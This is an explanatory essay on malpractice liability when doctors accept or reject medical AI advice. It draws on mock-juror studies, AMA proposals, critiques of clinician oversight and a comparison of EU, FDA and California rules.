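For an individual clinician, malpractice law is usually a more immediate concern than any of these rules. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that patients in the United States and Germany generally have to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A doctor breaches that duty if she fails to do what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the circumstances, so she isn't automatically liable because she was wrong and the software was right.

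The clinician may still find it hard to defend herself. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for the delay if the lump turns out to be cancer.

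Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how jurors might judge such a disagreement. The university's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist being sued. 652 of them read that he had missed a brain bleed, while the other 682 read that he had missed lung cancer and the patient had died.

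The researchers randomly assigned the participants in each case to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI. In two, the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in the other two, the AI had flagged it. Some participants were told how often the AI was wrong. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met his duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for each group.

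| Version of the case | Sided with the plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned that 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and jurors learned that half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

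A correct flag from the AI raised the share siding with the plaintiff by about 17 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. The share did not clearly change in either case when the AI also missed the abnormality. For a radiologist who wants to avoid losing a lawsuit, missing an abnormality is therefore safer when the AI misses it too than when the AI flags it.

When jurors in the brain-bleed case knew that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, their support for the plaintiff fell by 24 points, to a level not significantly different from that of the group without AI. In the cancer case, support fell by less than six points, which could easily be due to chance with only about 136 people in each group. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two illnesses and their consequences differently.

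Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI "gets everything perfect", and that learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who disagrees with it. That may be right, but the false-alarm rate is a weaker defence than the jurors seem to have thought. If half of the AI's flags are correct, a flagged patient has an even chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. The rate doesn't show whether this bleed was easy to see, or whether the radiologist looked carefully.

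A real trial would probably bring out that point, because each side would call experts to explain the scan and the statistics. The participants read only a short account and didn't have to reach a verdict together. The experiment also covered only missed disease, which is half of the endocrinologist's dilemma. It didn't test how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false flag and harmed a healthy patient with an unnecessary biopsy.

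Even so, fear of a lawsuit could change how doctors respond to flags. Suppose missing a cancer is 9 times as bad for patients as an unnecessary biopsy. By the threshold rule, a doctor should order a biopsy when the risk of cancer is above 10%. If the AI's flag makes her worry about being sued, a miss might seem 19 times as bad to her, and she would order a biopsy at any risk above 5%. Patients with risks between 5% and 10% would then have biopsies mainly to protect her from a lawsuit. In Bettelheim (2026), *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bernstein raises a similar concern about extra scans and examinations, which can increase costs and make patients anxious.

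### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's group then tested whether a radiologist could protect himself by changing the order of his work. They again used the case of the missed brain bleed, which AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes. The radiologist was asked to rule out a bleed in a patient with a suspected stroke. He reported none, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse.

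Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions. In one, the AI flagged the scan before the radiologist read it, and he read it once. In the other, he read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. He reached the same wrong conclusion in both. Carey reports in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that 74.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff when he read the scan once and 52.9% when he read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56.3% for the group without AI in the earlier experiment.

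The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the jurors were apparently judging how carefully the radiologist had worked. Malpractice law can reasonably reward that care. But a hospital that adopts double reading to reassure juries still needs to find out whether the practice improves diagnosis. Radiologists could spend most of their time on the first reading and then glance at the AI's result, and the record would still show two readings.

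Double reading also takes longer. Virtual Radiologic, a US company whose radiologists read scans remotely, saves some time by using a second radiologist only when its AI disagrees with the first. The AI checks the scan after the first radiologist has signed the report. The second radiologist may return the case to the first, who decides whether to change the report. Ben Strong, the company's chief medical officer, told Carey that the company shows the AI's result late to avoid biasing the first reading. He estimates that an average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim every seven years, or about every 100,000 scans.

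### When the AI recommends unusual treatment

A treatment recommendation creates a different legal problem, because the AI may advise something most doctors wouldn't do. The legal scholar Nicholson Price and colleagues suggested that US law might discourage doctors from following such advice, since they could be sued for departing from standard care.

Tacconelli and colleagues tested this with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts usually rely on independent medical experts, while US juries choose between experts each side hired. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy harmed her. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners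 could have made the same decision.

The researchers report that participants judged it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it, and about equally reasonable to accept or reject non-standard advice. The ratings are easier to interpret when grouped by the dose the patient received, because a doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose gave a non-standard one.

| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended it: US adults | AI had advised against it: US adults | AI had recommended it: German physicians | AI had advised against it: German physicians |
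|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Among US adults, the AI's support added about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor gave. German physicians gave it more weight when the dose was non-standard, at about 0.8 points. So following an AI may protect a doctor who departs from usual practice, contrary to what Price and colleagues had feared.

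The differences are small, though, and every average is above 4, the middle of the scale. A doctor who rejected the AI's advice and gave an unusual dose still looked fairly reasonable to most groups. The study used only one case and told participants that the AI was the hospital's routine system. They might be less forgiving of a doctor who had followed an unfamiliar chatbot.

### Should doctors have legal protection?

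The AMA wants the law to move some of this liability away from doctors. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to Bruce (2026), *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that can require a customer to cover a vendor's legal losses.

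In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended when it injures a patient. It wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product. An earlier AMA principle, quoted in Nashville Medical News, likewise assigned liability to whoever requires the use of AI.

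An Alabama case shows why doctors are worried. A family sued over a death involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, a clause that sounds like a safeguard for patients.

Public opinion may push the same way. Johns Hopkins researchers, whom Bettelheim quotes, found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They argue that responsibility "unduly shifts" to doctors because people see them as controlling the technology. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, by contrast, sees courts increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

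There is still a good case for keeping doctors liable for some errors. Suppose software recommends penicillin for a woman whose record lists no allergies. She tells her doctor that penicillin once stopped her breathing, and he prescribes it anyway. The developer couldn't have known about the allergy, and the doctor could have prevented the harm in a few seconds. A law that protected him merely because he used the software would leave her without a claim against the person most clearly at fault.

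Liability may also give doctors a reason to check, but the evidence for this is thin. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible had no effect in Liu and Wu's trial, though they faced no risk of losing a lawsuit.

The effect of the AMA's protection depends on what "used as intended" means. If the intended use includes an independent check, the protection wouldn't cover a doctor who skipped it, and courts would still have to decide how much checking was enough. If the intended use doesn't include a check, the protection would remove one reason for doctors to check.

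Injured patients also need somebody to pay for their treatment and lost income. If a state protected doctors first and dealt with vendors' contracts later, some patients might have nobody to sue. Suing a developer is difficult because the patient may have to prove what went wrong inside a system that nobody can easily inspect, a problem the review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* emphasises. The EU's revised directive on defective products makes this somewhat easier for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, because it treats software as a product and allows claims against manufacturers without proof of negligence.

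### Four views of what is wrong with clinician oversight

Several critics think the problem starts before any court case, because regulators expect too much of the clinician. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *The BMJ* that the "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They say the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, although clinicians are already at the limits of their time and attention. They also point out that hospitals often develop their own emergency-department risk scores, that doctors often use general-purpose chatbots, and that many of these tools are unregulated, which may leave the clinician as the only check.

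In *The Lancet*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues go further and call this oversight more symbolic than protective (excerpted in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *Who's really in the loop?*). Their reasons are that AI can spread existing inequities on a very large scale, that a single reviewer can't see some of the harms to particular groups, and that clinicians lack the conditions they need to question the output properly. They think relying on constant human review is unrealistic and may even increase risk in poorer countries, where one clinician may care for a very large number of patients.

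Some clinicians' review is more than "symbolic". The physicians in Chanda's study, for example, usually kept their own correct answers when the assistant gave wrong ones. But Abulibdeh and colleagues are right that clinicians can't see some harms at the bedside, such as the racial bias that Obermeyer's team found.

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) is more concerned with how much clinicians vary. He divides the work of governing medical AI among national bodies such as the FDA, the hospital that uses a product, and the individual clinician. A large share falls to clinicians, and research suggests they are poorly prepared for it. He asks how policymakers should set performance standards that allow for differences between clinicians and between the situations they face.

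For example, software might give the right diagnosis in 90% of cases on its own, while experienced specialists who use it reach 94% and tired generalists on a night shift reach 86%. If a regulator tested it only with the specialists, hospitals might reasonably conclude that human review makes it safer, and then use it at night, when the generalists' review would lower its accuracy.

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen agree that involving a clinician isn't enough, but they propose to repair oversight by giving clinicians what they need to do it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. Hospitals would have to plan for these from the time they buy a tool until they retire it.

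Abulibdeh and colleagues also want to change who holds power. They propose treating AI as one input among several in a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI. A community body could act on a pattern of harm that no single doctor would notice, but it would need access to hospital data and analysts to interpret it. Without both, its members would judge the software from a few cases, much as clinicians do.

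### Testing the laws against the four conditions

The laws provide some of van de Sande's conditions much better than others.

| Condition | EU AI Act | FDA guidance on exempt software | California's insurance law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Developers must explain the system's limits, and hospitals must choose competent, trained people | Developers should explain the data, logic and test results | The reviewer must be competent in the clinical issues, but needn't understand the software |
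| Time | No minimum, though hospitals must provide "necessary support" | Urgent decisions generally fail the test, but hospitals needn't set aside time for others | No minimum time for a review |
| Authority | Hospitals must give it to the overseer | Not covered | Only a qualified professional can deny care as medically unnecessary |
| Ability to intervene | The overseer must be able to reject the output and stop the system | The clinician must be able to review the basis of the advice | The reviewer decides the case, but can't change the software |

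The EU's rule comes closest to meeting all four, once it applies. Its main weakness is that it doesn't explicitly require enough time to check a recommendation, though the Act's phrase "necessary support" could reasonably include it. Suppose a doctor sees 25 patients a day and needs four minutes to check each AI-written summary against the record, or 100 minutes in total. If the summaries save her three minutes per patient, or 75 minutes in total, the hospital saves time only if she checks less thoroughly, and its managers may have bought the software to fit in more appointments.

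An explanation also gives clinicians only part of what they need to know. The AMA gives the example of an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. A doctor may understand exactly how the software works and still be unable to verify its inputs. Bettelheim cites legal and medical experts who worry that software might misjudge how urgent a case is without the attending doctor's knowledge. The doctor would then have the legal authority to overrule the software but would not know there was a reason to.

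Formal authority can be weak in other ways. California's reviewer can approve care that the software would have refused, but she may work for an insurer that tracks how many denials she reverses. A hospital doctor may be free to reject an alert but have to write a paragraph each time, while accepting it takes one click. An inspector checking whether clinicians really have authority would have to look at these pressures as well as the written policy.

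In practice, the overseer can also usually intervene only in the care of individual patients. Under EU law, the overseer can reject a sepsis score or stop the system, but the hospital is more likely to find a faulty label through its separate duty to monitor the system.

It would be fairer to make each party answer for the conditions it controls. Developers control most of the information about how a system works and where it fails. Hospitals control staffing, the rules for overrides and whether doctors have to use the tool at all. Clinicians control how carefully they use the time and information they have. In the thyroid case, if the endocrinologist had the earlier scans, half an hour and a colleague to consult, but dismissed the flag without looking again, it would be reasonable to hold her liable for a missed cancer. If the hospital had given her two minutes and no way to see why the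 tool had flagged the lump, the hospital should bear much of the liability.
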